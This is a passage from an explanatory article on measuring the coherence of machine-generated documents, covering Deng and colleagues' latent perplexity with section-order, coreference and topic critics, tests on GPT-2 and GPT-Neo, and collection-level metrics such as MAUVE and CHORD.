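| A | Founding, Products, Closure | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.15 |
| B | Founding, Founding, Closure | 0.5, 0.02, 0.4 | 1.84 | 6.30 |

Article B describes the founding twice, and the transition to the second account contributes about 70 per cent of the article's total surprisal. Latent perplexity is an average, like word perplexity, but here it is taken over three labels rather than a thousand tokens, so one unlikely transition nearly triples it. Both articles could be equally fluent and have the same word perplexity.

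The scores mean little without the score of real articles. If real articles average 2.6, article A is typical and article B is an outlier. Real articles never reach the minimum of 1 because writers organise their articles differently. Deng and colleagues show that the best prior for a critic is the one that matches how often each sequence of labels occurs in real documents. With that prior, the score of real documents measures how varied their outlines are.

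The choice of critic determines which faults the method can detect. In a side experiment, Deng and colleagues trained two models on English sentences paired with German, Spanish or French translations. A correct translation never mixes languages. One model predicted each word based on the words before it, and the other predicted all the words independently. The critic was a topic model with three topics, which came to correspond to the three languages. Real translations and the first model's translations each stayed almost entirely within one topic, while the second model's were spread across several.

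### A language with a known answer

Deng and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial language, where they could use the true process as the critic. A document in this language is a chain of 50 hidden states, each of 256 possible kinds. The next state depends only on the current one, with randomly drawn transition probabilities. Each state produces a short string of random letters ending in a special marker. The language has 10,000 of these strings, each 4 to 11 tokens long including the marker. Each string belongs to only one state, with about 39 strings per state, so the hidden states can be inferred without error by splitting the text at the markers and looking up each string.

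They trained a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters on 51,200 documents, and kept 6,400 more for validation and 6,400 for the final test. For comparison, they trained a *hidden semi-Markov model*. Like the true process, this model moves through a chain of hidden states, each of which produces several tokens before the next begins. It had 800 states and 1.6 billion parameters. It was this large because it used a list of 250,000 candidate strings, since giving it the 10,000 correct ones would have been an unfair advantage.

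| | Word perplexity on held-out text | Latent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 1.99 | 44.30 |
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 2.05 | 47.24 |
| Transformer | 2.28 | 64.80 |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 66.80.) The latent column shows how each model's documents scored under the true transition table. On average, the transformer's steps from state to state were about as surprising as an even choice among 65 options, compared with 44 in the real language. Deng and colleagues conclude that the transformer is nearly as good at predicting the next word but has not learned the higher-level transitions, a result they call surprising.

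### How close is 2.28 to 1.99?

The gap looks small because it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in this language are easy to predict. With 10,000 strings over 52 letters, the first three letters nearly always identify the string and so determine the rest. The transformer has to work out which string comes next only once per hidden state.

So it makes sense to count the loss per state. The transformer's excess loss over the true process is ln(2.28/1.99), or 0.136 nats per token (a *nat* is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural). Strings average about 7.5 tokens, so the excess is roughly 1 nat per state and 51 nats per document. On average across the 50 steps, the transformer gives the correct continuation a little over a third of the probability it should have.

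A model that knew every string and its state, but treated all 256 states as equally likely to come next, would lose ln(256/44.30), or about 1.75 nats per state. Spread over 7.5 tokens, that raises the perplexity from 1.99, the value with perfect knowledge of the transitions, to only about 2.51. The transformer, at 2.28, is more than halfway between the two. Some of its loss may come from imperfectly learned strings, but 2.28 is a poor perplexity for this language however the loss is divided between strings and transitions.

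The hidden semi-Markov model gives a further check. The table below expresses both scores as an excess over the true process, in nats per state:

| | Excess on held-out text | Excess of generated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The transformer did far worse on both measures, by a factor of about five on held-out text and six on its own documents. Word perplexity had also shown the problem, but the gap was small enough to overlook easily. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict words almost perfectly and still miss the structure behind them. It does show that the transformer's documents contained too many improbable transitions between states. Latent perplexity showed that the fault was in the order of the states, which word perplexity alone could not have shown.

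The 2022 result is also weak evidence about what transformers can learn. The training documents held about 2.5 million transitions, or 38 for each possible pair of states, and the hidden semi-Markov model learned most of the structure from them. But the transformer had no built-in notion of a hidden state and had to discover from the text alone which strings were interchangeable. Later experiments on other artificial languages gave transformers more training data. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 268 million 32-token sentences built by five levels of hidden rules, roughly 450 times as many tokens as the 2022 transformer had. Its loss came within 0.033 nats per sentence of the optimum, or 0.001 per token, compared with 0.136 per token for the 2022 transformer. This isn't a controlled test of training size, because the two languages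 differ and Cagnetta and Acevedo report only one grammar and one training run. But it shows that a transformer can learn layered hidden structure almost perfectly from text alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found that GPT-type models could learn artificial grammars with sentences hundreds of tokens long and generate correct sentences from them. Results on Markov chains are more mixed. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, found that transformers learned more slowly and less accurately than recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on every kind of hidden Markov model they tried. The transformers failed to learn some of these models, particularly those where the text rarely revealed the hidden state. However, they did better on models with randomly drawn probabilities, which are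 the closest to the language of Deng and colleagues. There, a transformer of fixed depth learned to infer the hidden states accurately at every length tested, at least when its training data included the correct probabilities of the states.

### Predicting text and producing it

A model can predict words well and still generate text with the wrong structure, even if the 2022 experiment doesn't separate the two. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a mixture of a good model and a bad one that would do this in the artificial language too. Suppose 1 per cent of the mixture's documents come from the true process, and the rest from a process that chooses each state at random and then generates a correct string for it. The mixture then loses at most 4.6 nats per document relative to the true process. Over about 375 tokens, this raises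 the perplexity from 1.99 to no more than 2.01, which is better than either trained model. But 99 per cent of the documents have their states in random order, and the mixture's latent perplexity would be at least 250.

Theis and colleagues point out that if the second component instead reproduces training examples, 99 per cent of the samples look perfect and the held-out score again hardly changes. Good samples therefore don't guarantee a good model either, and a model that has memorised a few documents could match the data's latent perplexity.

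A small enough loss per document limits how far generated text can diverge from real text. Pinsker's inequality converts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions into a bound on how much the probabilities they assign to any event can differ. For the 0.033 nats per sentence that Cagnetta and Acevedo report, the bound is about 13 percentage points, so no kind of ungrammatical sentence could make up more than about 13 per cent of that model's output. The inequality gives no useful bound for the 4.6 nats of the mixture or the 51 nats of the 2022 transformer.

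Nobody can do this calculation for human text, because it requires the unknown loss of a perfect model. A model with a perplexity of 12 on Wikipedia might be a fraction of a nat per article from the optimum or hundreds of nats, which is the best argument for examining generated documents directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example from outside ordinary prose in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which studies models of games, logic puzzles and navigation, where the true hidden states are known. The models did well on existing tests of whether they had captured those states, but new tests based on a theorem about formal languages showed that their representation of the states was much less coherent than it had seemed.

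### Where the comparison can mislead

With real documents, researchers have to design the critic themselves, and an uninformative one makes the method useless. If the critic for the artificial language gave all 256 states equal probability at every step, every document would score 256. Even a more informative critic can miss problems. The critic in the shop example scores each section using only the one before it, so an article that alternated between products and staff four times would pass if each single step were common. Deng and colleagues defend imperfect critics by arguing that a good language model should match real text under any critic. This is right, so a clear difference in scores is informative even with a crude critic, but a match may only mean that the critic was too crude to detect a difference.

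Section labels for real articles can be wrong, a problem the artificial language didn't have. Deng and colleagues labelled real articles with BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained further to name the type of a section from its text. On human-written articles it chose the correct type 89 per cent of the time for biomedical papers, 88 per cent for Wikipedia and 73 per cent for a collection of scientific preprints. Each transition involves two labels, so if errors were independent, only about half the transitions in the preprints would have both labels right. A single error can change a score substantially. If the classifier took article A's section on products for a second founding section, its score would go from 2.15 to 6.30, the same as article B's. Running real documents through the same classifier helps, because its errors then affect both sides of the comparison, but a classifier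 trained on human sections may make more mistakes, or different ones, on generated text.

A lower latent perplexity isn't always better. Like generative perplexity, it also falls when the generator's output is less varied. If $Q$ is the distribution of label sequences in the generated documents, then

$$\log \text{Latent PPL} = \frac{1}{M}\left[H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_c)\right]$$

In the artificial language, a generator that always moved to the most probable next state would score well below the 44.30 of real documents, and would probably spend much of each document repeating the same loop of states. One of the language models that Deng and colleagues tested on real articles scored slightly below the human text. They attribute this to the score favouring common patterns and suggest adding a measure of diversity, which they left to future work. The issue matters in practice for newer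 models, because Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Argument Collapse* that essays by five leading models followed a more regular order of paragraph types than essays by people.

The sensible target is therefore the score of real documents, and a score above or below it counts as a fault. But a matching score can hide two opposite faults. If half of a model's shop articles had a latent perplexity of 1.5 because they all followed the same outline, and the other half had 4.5 because their sections were jumbled, the collection would score 2.6, just like the real articles. Deng and colleagues also looked at individual transitions and at the highest-scoring documents, which guards against this to some extent.

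Finally, each critic is designed to cover only one aspect of a text. If an article went through founding, products and closure in the usual order but gave the owner a different name in every section, the critic for section order would still give it 2.15, the same as article A. Detecting the changed name requires a critic whose hidden variables are the people in the text.

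## Section order, coreference and topics in generated documents

Deng and colleagues built three critics for real articles, which separately score the order of an article's sections, how it refers to its people, and its mix of topics. They tested versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-Neo, a 2021 model trained on more diverse text. Both are very small by 2026 standards.

### Section order with and without titles

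The articles were biomedical papers from PubMed, scientific preprints from arXiv and English Wikipedia articles. Deng and colleagues discarded articles with rare section titles, very long or very short sections, or too few sections. The median article had four sections in all three collections, but the collections differed in most other ways.

| Collection | Training articles | Section types | Median section length (tokens) |
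|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 32,350 | 27 | 518 |
| arXiv | 4,910 | 50 | 788 |
| Wikipedia | 111,400 | 96 | 122 |

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million) on each collection. One version trained on articles in which every section began with its title, and the other on the same articles with only a special marker between sections. Each model then wrote whole articles from scratch. The researchers deleted the titles from the generated articles, so the BERT classifier had to identify each section's type from its text alone for both versions.

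The critic in this experiment is a table that gives the probability that each section type follows another, opens a document, or ends one.

| Collection | Model | Word perplexity, titles | Word perplexity, no titles | Latent perplexity, titles | Latent perplexity, no titles | Latent perplexity, real articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | GPT-2 | 11.38 | 11.50 | 2.68 | 3.76 | 2.58 |
| PubMed | GPT-Neo | 10.96 | 11.09 | 4.17 | 7.92 | 2.58 |
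| arXiv | GPT-2 | 13.94 | 14.13 | 6.72 | 9.52 | 3.87 |
| arXiv | GPT-Neo | 12.73 | 12.85 | 9.01 | 18.64 | 3.87 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 15.38 | 15.84 | 4.67 | 5.47 | 4.80 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-Neo | 16.35 | 16.86 | 6.48 | 10.22 | 4.80 |

Removing the titles raised word perplexity by 1 to 3 per cent and latent perplexity by 17 to 107 per cent. Word perplexity was also a poor indicator of section order. GPT-Neo predicted words better than GPT-2 on PubMed and arXiv, but its articles had worse section order on all three collections, with or without titles.

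Section order can have very little effect on word perplexity. A model that treated all 50 section types in arXiv papers as equally likely to come next would lose ln(50/3.87), or about 2.6 nats, per section compared with a model that used the real transition probabilities. Over a section of 788 tokens, that loss would raise perplexity by 0.3 per cent. On Wikipedia, where sections are much shorter, treating all section types as equally likely would raise perplexity by about 2.5 per cent.

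Only GPT-2 with section titles scored close to the real articles, and only on PubMed and Wikipedia, so the usual summary of this experiment, that the models could order their sections with titles but not without them, is too simple. GPT-Neo scored far from the real articles on all three datasets. On arXiv, GPT-2's articles with titles scored 6.72, against 3.87 for real ones. The arXiv figures are the least reliable of the three, because that collection was by far the smallest and the classifier had the most trouble with its section types.

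The title effect may arise because the models couldn't fit enough text into their context. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens and GPT-Neo 2,048, so if a section fills the whole window, the model can't see what came before it. To check, Deng and colleagues made a collection of Wikipedia articles with no section longer than 500 tokens, so that any two neighbouring sections fit into either window. Real articles in this collection scored 4.78. GPT-2 scored 5.18 with titles and 6.24 without, and GPT-Neo scored 6.54 and 10.72. The penalty for removing titles was slightly larger than on the full Wikipedia collection, so the window can't explain it there.

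The control covers only Wikipedia, though. On arXiv, two sections of median length total about 1,575 tokens, far more than GPT-2's context window holds, and this limit may well explain some of the arXiv gap. But GPT-Neo did worse with a context window twice as long.

### What the models got wrong

Deng and colleagues counted a step from one section type to the next as an error if the critic gave it a probability below 1 per cent. Errors made up 7.5 per cent of the steps in GPT-2's Wikipedia articles without titles and 5.5 per cent with them. The most common error was writing the same kind of section twice in a row, such as two plot summaries or two sections on a person's career. Repetition made up 26 per cent of the errors without titles and 18 per cent with them, or about 2.0 and 1.0 per cent of all steps. Titles therefore halved the repetition but cut the other errors by only a fifth.

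Some of these "errors" are good writing. The second most common error without titles was going from the introduction to a section on "life and career", which is a normal way to begin a biography. It counts as an error because the critic pools articles on all subjects and treats "career", "playing career" and "life and career" as unrelated types, so each is rare after an introduction.

An article that GPT-2 wrote about a Toledo Township in Pennsylvania shows what the critic can and can't detect. The article has an introduction, a section on geography, two sections in a row on demographics, and a list of notable people. The demographics sections cover the 2000 and 2010 censuses in nearly the same sentences, with different figures. The critic flags the second because the usual section after demographics is education. The fault is mild, since a human editor might have put both censuses under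 one heading. The article also places the township in Dauphin County in its introduction and in Dutchess County in the next section. This contradiction doesn't affect the score, because both sections are of the expected type.

Human judgments of how articles were organized agreed with latent perplexity. Five graduate students practised on real PubMed articles to learn which section types usually follow which. They then labelled the sections of real and generated articles and judged whether each article's organization made sense, with 71 to 128 ratings per source.

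| Source of articles | Word perplexity | Latent perplexity | Rated coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, no titles | 11.09 | 7.92 | 50% |
| GPT-Neo, titles | 10.96 | 4.17 | 66% |
| GPT-2, no titles | 11.50 | 3.76 | 71% |
| GPT-2, titles | 11.38 | 2.68 | 88% |
| Real articles | – | 2.58 | 87% |

Latent perplexity ranks the five sources in almost the same order as the ratings do. GPT-2 with titles and real articles are too close to separate with only about a hundred ratings each. Word perplexity ranks the two models in the opposite order from the ratings.

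This is good evidence that the critic's labels and probabilities are sound, but weaker evidence that latent perplexity measures coherence as a reader would understand it. The raters were told to judge only the order of section types and to ignore repeated sentences and obviously wrong numbers. The arrangements they rejected most often were a case report with no introduction and a paper that went from methods to discussion without results.

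### A title as a plan or as a cue

Deng and colleagues conclude that transformers are not strong at discourse coherence without explicit markers. Their experiment leaves open at least two explanations for why a marker would help.

A title could work as a plan. A model that writes titles has to choose the next section's type in a few tokens, from a small set of familiar headings, before it writes the section. Learning which heading tends to follow which is much easier than learning the order of sections from hundreds of tokens of prose. Deng and colleagues suggest that this resembles *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Without titles, the model chooses the section's type implicitly through its opening words. Because it draws each word at random from its probabilities, a chance opening like "As of the census of" commits it to a section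 on demographics, even if the article already has one.

A title could also be just a nearby cue that makes some words more likely. The text under "Demographics" would then stick more closely to demographics and be easier to classify. Without the title, a section may wander between subjects and get the wrong label, which raises latent perplexity even if the intended order was fine. Misclassification causes some false repetitions. Two career sections in a row make up 0.08 per cent of steps in real Wikipedia articles, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the classifier. The figure is 0.13 per cent in GPT-2's articles with titles and 0.26 per cent in those without.

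The word perplexities give the cue explanation some support. The arXiv gap for GPT-2, 14.13 against 13.94, amounts to roughly 11 nats per section of median length. Knowing the order of sections can account for at most about 2.6 of those nats. The rest must arise either because titles are easy tokens that lower the average or because a title helps the model predict the words beneath it.

The human ratings suggest that the effect is not only a labelling artefact. People labelled the sections themselves and judged 88 per cent of GPT-2's articles with titles coherent, compared with 71 per cent of those without. But the instructions told them to reject an article if a section was too garbled to label, so clearer sections would also have raised the ratings.

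Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model all its titles at the start, as an outline, and none later. They could also put the wrong title above a section and see whether the next section followed from the title or the text. Deng and colleagues did neither. Their results do show that GPT-2 could learn a typical order of sections from these articles, since with titles it matched real articles on two of the three collections. Without titles, it was worse at recognizing from the prose what kind of section it had just written, or at acting on that.

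Newer models also benefit less from plans than the title effect might suggest. *LongEval* (2025, unrelated to the retrieval benchmark of the same name) tested models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on writing papers, blog posts and Wikipedia articles from a content plan. Redundancy remained a major problem. InternLM2.5-7B, for example, scored 81 for following its plan but only 60 for avoiding redundancy. Even when a plan sets the topic of each section, the model can still write the same thing in two of them.

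### Chains of mentions in film articles

The coreference critic uses only a text's references to people. Deng and colleagues restricted this experiment to Wikipedia articles about films, because plot summaries have many characters who often refer to one another. The automatic tool neuralcoref found the mentions of people in each article and grouped them by person. Deng and colleagues kept the pronouns but replaced names and nouns with one of four codes, Male, Female, Plural or None, depending on which pronouns the tool had most often linked to that person. Numbers distinguished the people, and a separate symbol marked the end of each sentence.

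The first four sentences about Ida Brandt would come out like this, with slashes for the sentence boundaries:

> Female₀ / her₀ Male₁ / / she₀ him₁

The critic is a *5-gram model*, which estimates the probability of each symbol from the four before it. It gives "him₁" a high probability after the sequence Male₁, boundary, boundary, she₀, because a man is available and the text has just mentioned a woman in the same sentence. If the passage said "She borrowed money from her", the tool would have to link "her" to Ida or treat it as a new woman, both much less probable. Deng and colleagues smoothed the probabilities so that sequences missing from the training articles still got a small probability.

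Real film articles had a latent perplexity of 6.26. GPT-2's articles scored 7.22 and GPT-Neo's 6.93, so both models referred to people in less typical ways than human writers do. GPT-Neo, which was clearly worse at section order, was slightly better here. (The main text of the paper says these models had trained with section titles, and its appendix says without.)

Deng and colleagues point out that a difference from human writing isn't necessarily an error. Some of the sequences behind the gap look like mistakes, such as a "himself" with no man nearby, or "they" when the text has mentioned only one person. Others are just clumsy. One sequence that GPT-2 overused names a man in one sentence and then names him twice in the next, where a person would have written "he" at least once. "Niels said that Niels was tired" is easy to follow, but hardly anyone would write it. Another sequence goes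 from a pronoun back to the name within a single sentence.

Style alone can therefore change the score. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when three language models revised people's essays, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, making the style less personal. A critic of this kind would score such a revision as very unlike the original, even if every remaining pronoun were clear.

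The coreference tool introduces its own mistakes. In one of GPT-2's film plots, it linked a "he", a "him", a "his" and the name Raja Rao to the same man, so that Rao tells himself that he is his own father. Deng and colleagues present this as an implausible reference that the critic correctly flagged. The passage is muddled, but it could also describe someone telling another character who his father is, which is an ordinary film twist. In a different plot, the tool linked the pronoun "his" to a henchwoman, so the data recorded her as male.

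Mistakes like these are hard to avoid. *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) tried coreference tools from spaCy and Stanford on short, simple stories and abandoned both after checking the results by hand. As with the section classifier, using the same tool on real and generated articles removes only part of the problem.

The short memory of a 5-gram model also causes false alarms. In one generated passage, Wayne talks to Jennifer, and in the next sentence she tells "him" how she feels. The critic rated "him" as very unlikely because the last mention of Wayne was more than four symbols earlier.

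The gender coding can detect a character who is "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next, but it misrepresents people who are neither male nor female. It also hides the kind of failure that matters most in a long story. If Ida Brandt became Ingrid Brandt halfway through, the tool would probably treat Ingrid as a new person, and the sequence would show another Female entering the plot. New characters often appear in film plots, so the score would hardly change. If a character were "he" in every sentence after the first, the tool would code the character as male from the start, and only the first pronoun would look out of place.

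The coreference result is the weakest of the three. It shows that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo distributed names and pronouns differently from Wikipedia's film articles, but this critic can't measure how often a reader would have lost track of who was who.

### Topics that occur together

For topical structure, the critic was a *correlated topic model* with 100 topics. A topic in such a model is a list of word probabilities. One topic might give high probabilities to "poem", "verse" and "stanza". Each document has a vector *z* of 100 numbers, one for the strength of each topic. The model draws this vector from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose covariance matrix Σ records which topics tend to be strong in the same document:

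$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad P_c(x \mid z) = \prod_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i\,\phi_{i,x_n}$$

Here $\phi_{i,x_n}$ is the probability of the document's *n*-th word under topic *i*, and the softmax function turns the strengths into shares that add up to 1. With three topics, for example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 would become shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Deng and colleagues chose this model over the more common latent Dirichlet allocation because the latter cannot represent that two topics go together.

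They inferred *z* for each real and generated article and computed how probable it was under the Gaussian. Each article has only one vector, so there is no sequence to average over, and they report the negative logarithm itself. The score's size depends on the scale of the topic strengths, so only differences between scores are meaningful. All the models in this experiment were trained without titles.

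| | PubMed | arXiv | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 174.43 | 163.95 | 124.70 |
| GPT-2 | 172.70 | 161.40 | 123.30 |
| GPT-Neo | 172.81 | 163.17 | 124.35 |

For comparison, Deng and colleagues used the Wikipedia critic to score biomedical papers generated by the GPT-2 trained on PubMed. These papers scored 140.10, which is 15.4 above real Wikipedia articles, while GPT-2's generated Wikipedia articles differed from the real ones by only 1.4. The maps of which topics go together also looked much the same for real and generated articles, which suggests that models that struggled to order sections had no trouble choosing topics that belong together.

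All six scores for generated documents are slightly below those for real articles. A lower score can mean more typical output, so the models may have stayed a little too close to the most common mixtures of topics. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error ranges.

Choosing compatible topics is the easier task, partly because the critic doesn't use word order. Adding a second demographics section to an article about a township barely changes its mixture of topics, so the score would hardly change.

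Topics are also easier to learn than section order. In an article about a poet, almost every noun is evidence that words like "publisher" are coming, so even a short context helps predict them, and the model gets a training signal from each one. An article with four sections has only three transitions to learn from, and the clue to each may be hundreds of tokens back. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it is fairly sensitive to topic, which affects many of them, but insensitive to section order, which affects few.

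The average score over a collection hides some very bad articles. In the arXiv experiment, GPT-2's articles averaged 161.40, but the highest score for a single article was 280.88. That article repeated a phrase about "the quenched version of the hamiltonian" over and over. Another, at 224.74, did the same with "the electrostatic potential". Scoring articles one by one exposes these failures, even though the collection as a whole looks almost human.

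### Larger and newer models

If the problems with order and coreference came from the models being small, larger ones should do better. Deng and colleagues repeated the two Wikipedia experiments with all four sizes of GPT-2.

| GPT-2 size (parameters) | Word perplexity, no titles | Section order, titles | Section order, no titles | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 15.84 | 4.67 | 5.47 | 7.22 |
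| 345 million | 13.32 | 4.79 | 5.58 | 7.64 |
| 742 million | 12.52 | 4.90 | 5.75 | 7.27 |
| 1.5 billion | 11.99 | 4.75 | 5.56 | 7.62 |
| Real articles | – | 4.80 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

Word perplexity fell by a quarter, but the latent perplexities did not improve. The result for section order with titles is not very informative, because the smallest model already matched the real articles and had no room to improve. The other two latent perplexities stayed above the figure for real articles at every model size, with no trend in either direction.

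This GPT-2 result is a poor basis for predicting how later models will perform. The study only tested models up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues noted that some abilities seem to appear only in models with tens of billions. *LongEval*, which grades the quality of long texts instead of comparing label sequences, found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same series. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored highest, with 82 out of 100 on papers and 83 on blog posts.

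Researchers have since used other methods to compare how newer models and people organize their writing. The most similar comparison is Kim and colleagues' 2026 study of argumentative essays. They gave five leading models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates and 61 *Boston Review* forums, which people had already answered in writing. A language model then labelled the role of every paragraph, such as thesis, support, rebuttal or proposal. The table below shows what came after a support paragraph.

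| Next paragraph | People, *Times* | Models, *Times* | People, *Review* | Models, *Review* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

GPT-2 typically erred by repeating a section type, but in these essays it was people who stayed with the same type of paragraph, while the models moved quickly to a recommendation. The models usually opened with a thesis, gave some support and ended with a proposal. They kept close to that structure even when the prompt asked for varied essays or supplied a particular writer's main argument and tone.

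An arc this regular would probably have a low latent perplexity, perhaps lower than that of the human essays. The comparison is biased, though, because hundreds of invited writers wrote the human essays and five models wrote the others, and hundreds of people would probably vary more.

Fiction shows the same tendency. *StoryScope* (2026) described stories only by narrative features, such as plot, characters and use of time, not wording. These features separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2 per cent (macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both groups equally). The AI stories tended to have tidy, single-track plots, while the human ones had more flashbacks and other departures from chronological order.

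*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that models writing Chinese fiction from the same opening used nearly the same sequence of stock plot steps, with a strong preference for battles. The paper attributes this to an inability to understand what those steps do in a story. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the three models it examined had done relatively well on a test of exactly that understanding. A preference for the most common continuation would explain the similarity even if the models understood the steps.

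One recent comparison, which includes perplexity, finds the human texts more coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study by Lappin, Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The researchers measured how well each story maintained references to the same characters, how long the characters stayed in the story, how its topics changed, how varied its implicit relations were, and how closely its characters matched the pictures. People scored higher on everything except the match with the pictures.

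The human stories averaged 0.50 across the five measures, and the models' stories averaged between 0.32 and 0.45. With a longer prompt that asked for more detail, the human stories averaged 0.48 and the models' stories 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model came close to the human score. The overall score depends on the debatable assumption that a wider range of implicit relations makes a story more coherent.

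Generative perplexity gave the opposite result, by a much larger margin, and would have ranked the human stories last. When Qwen3-VL scored the stories written for the shorter prompt, the human ones had a perplexity of 13.58, and those of the other models had perplexities between 3.12 and 4.31. The human stories also had much higher perplexities under two other scoring models.

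## Metrics that compare whole collections of text

Deng and colleagues had to design a separate critic for each property they wanted to check. A more general method uses an *encoder*, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Texts that the encoder treats as alike get similar embeddings. Researchers embed a collection of human texts and a collection of generated ones, then measure the distance between the two sets of embeddings. They don't have to decide in advance which features matter or match each generated text with a human one.

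Comparing collections also exposes repetition across texts, which generative perplexity rewards. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of 3,000 real web texts with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9 and the variety of tokens within each text hardly changed, but SOL, the embedding-based distance they propose, rose sharply.

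### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, built the best-known metric of this kind. They wanted one number to cover two opposite errors: writing text that people would not write, and failing to write some of the text that they would. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-2 large reads each text. MAUVE keeps the *hidden state* at the last token, which is the vector of 1,280 numbers that the network has computed by that point. (This has nothing to do with the hidden states of Deng and colleagues' artificial language.)
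2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the vectors, human and generated together, into groups of similar texts, usually one group for every ten texts in a collection.
3. Counting gives the share of the human texts in each group, $P$, and the share of the generated texts, $Q$.
4. MAUVE compares both sets of shares with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the points

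$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

As $\lambda$ moves from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score. The score is 1 when the collections match and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The constant *c*, usually 5, only stretches the scale. MAUVE uses mixtures because a direct divergence between $P$ and $Q$ becomes infinite if some group contains texts from only one collection.

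On GPT-2's continuations of web text, MAUVE scores were 0.02 for greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest token, 0.88 for sampling from the full probabilities, and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. Generative perplexity, measured as the gap from the perplexity of human text, ranked greedy decoding (11.3) above full sampling (19.3), although greedy text is notoriously repetitive. Pillutla and colleagues also built a generator that writes random tokens for the first 15 per cent of a text, then steers its running perplexity to match that of human text. Its perplexity gap was only 0.05, but its MAUVE score was 0.06.

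MAUVE can miss incoherence that occurs before the end of a passage. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens. MAUVE fell from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end, but only to 0.898 when they were in the middle and 0.949 when they were at the start. With GPT-2 as the encoder, MAUVE represents each passage by the hidden state at its last token, which depends mostly on the text just before it. Reordering sentences while keeping the last one in place also did not reliably lower MAUVE with GPT-2 or RoBERTa as the encoder, but it did with ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words.

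*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) credits MAUVE's success to its clusters and finds them sensitive to damage to syntax and coherence. Together with the tests by He and colleagues, this suggests that the clusters can reflect incoherence, but only if the encoder is sensitive to it and the damage is in a part of the text that reaches the embedding.

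### How CHORD works

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, published a metric called CHORD in September 2026 that replaces both the encoder and the distance. It works like this:

1. Each passage goes into a fixed prompt, which says that the paragraph, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
2. Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads the prompt once, with no further training. CHORD keeps the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, 5,120 numbers from the third-to-last layer. The model never writes the word. Because the request comes after the passage, the last position has to condense the whole passage.
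3. CHORD measures the distance between the human and generated vectors by their *maximum mean discrepancy*.
4. It expresses that distance relative to the distances between collections of human text.

Maximum mean discrepancy is a standard way to test whether two samples come from the same source. It starts from a measure of similarity between two vectors:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

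The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. CHORD sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between human passages, so two passages at that distance have a similarity of about 0.61. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the generated collection, plus the average within the human one, minus twice the average between the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average similarity is 0.64 between generated passages, 0.60 between human passages, and 0.55 between a generated and a human passage. The result is 0.64 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. For two collections of the same kind, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. A collection that resembles human text on average but is too uniform also gets a positive result, because its passages are more similar to one another than to human ones.

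Even two collections of human passages never match exactly, so Liu and colleagues drew 200 pairs of separate human collections and computed the distance for each pair. A collection's final score is the number of standard deviations by which its distance exceeds the average for human pairs. Liu and colleagues put every rival metric on the same scale. These scores grow with the size of the collections, so they show how reliably a metric separates two collections but are a poor guide to how bad the text is.

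### Nine kinds of damage

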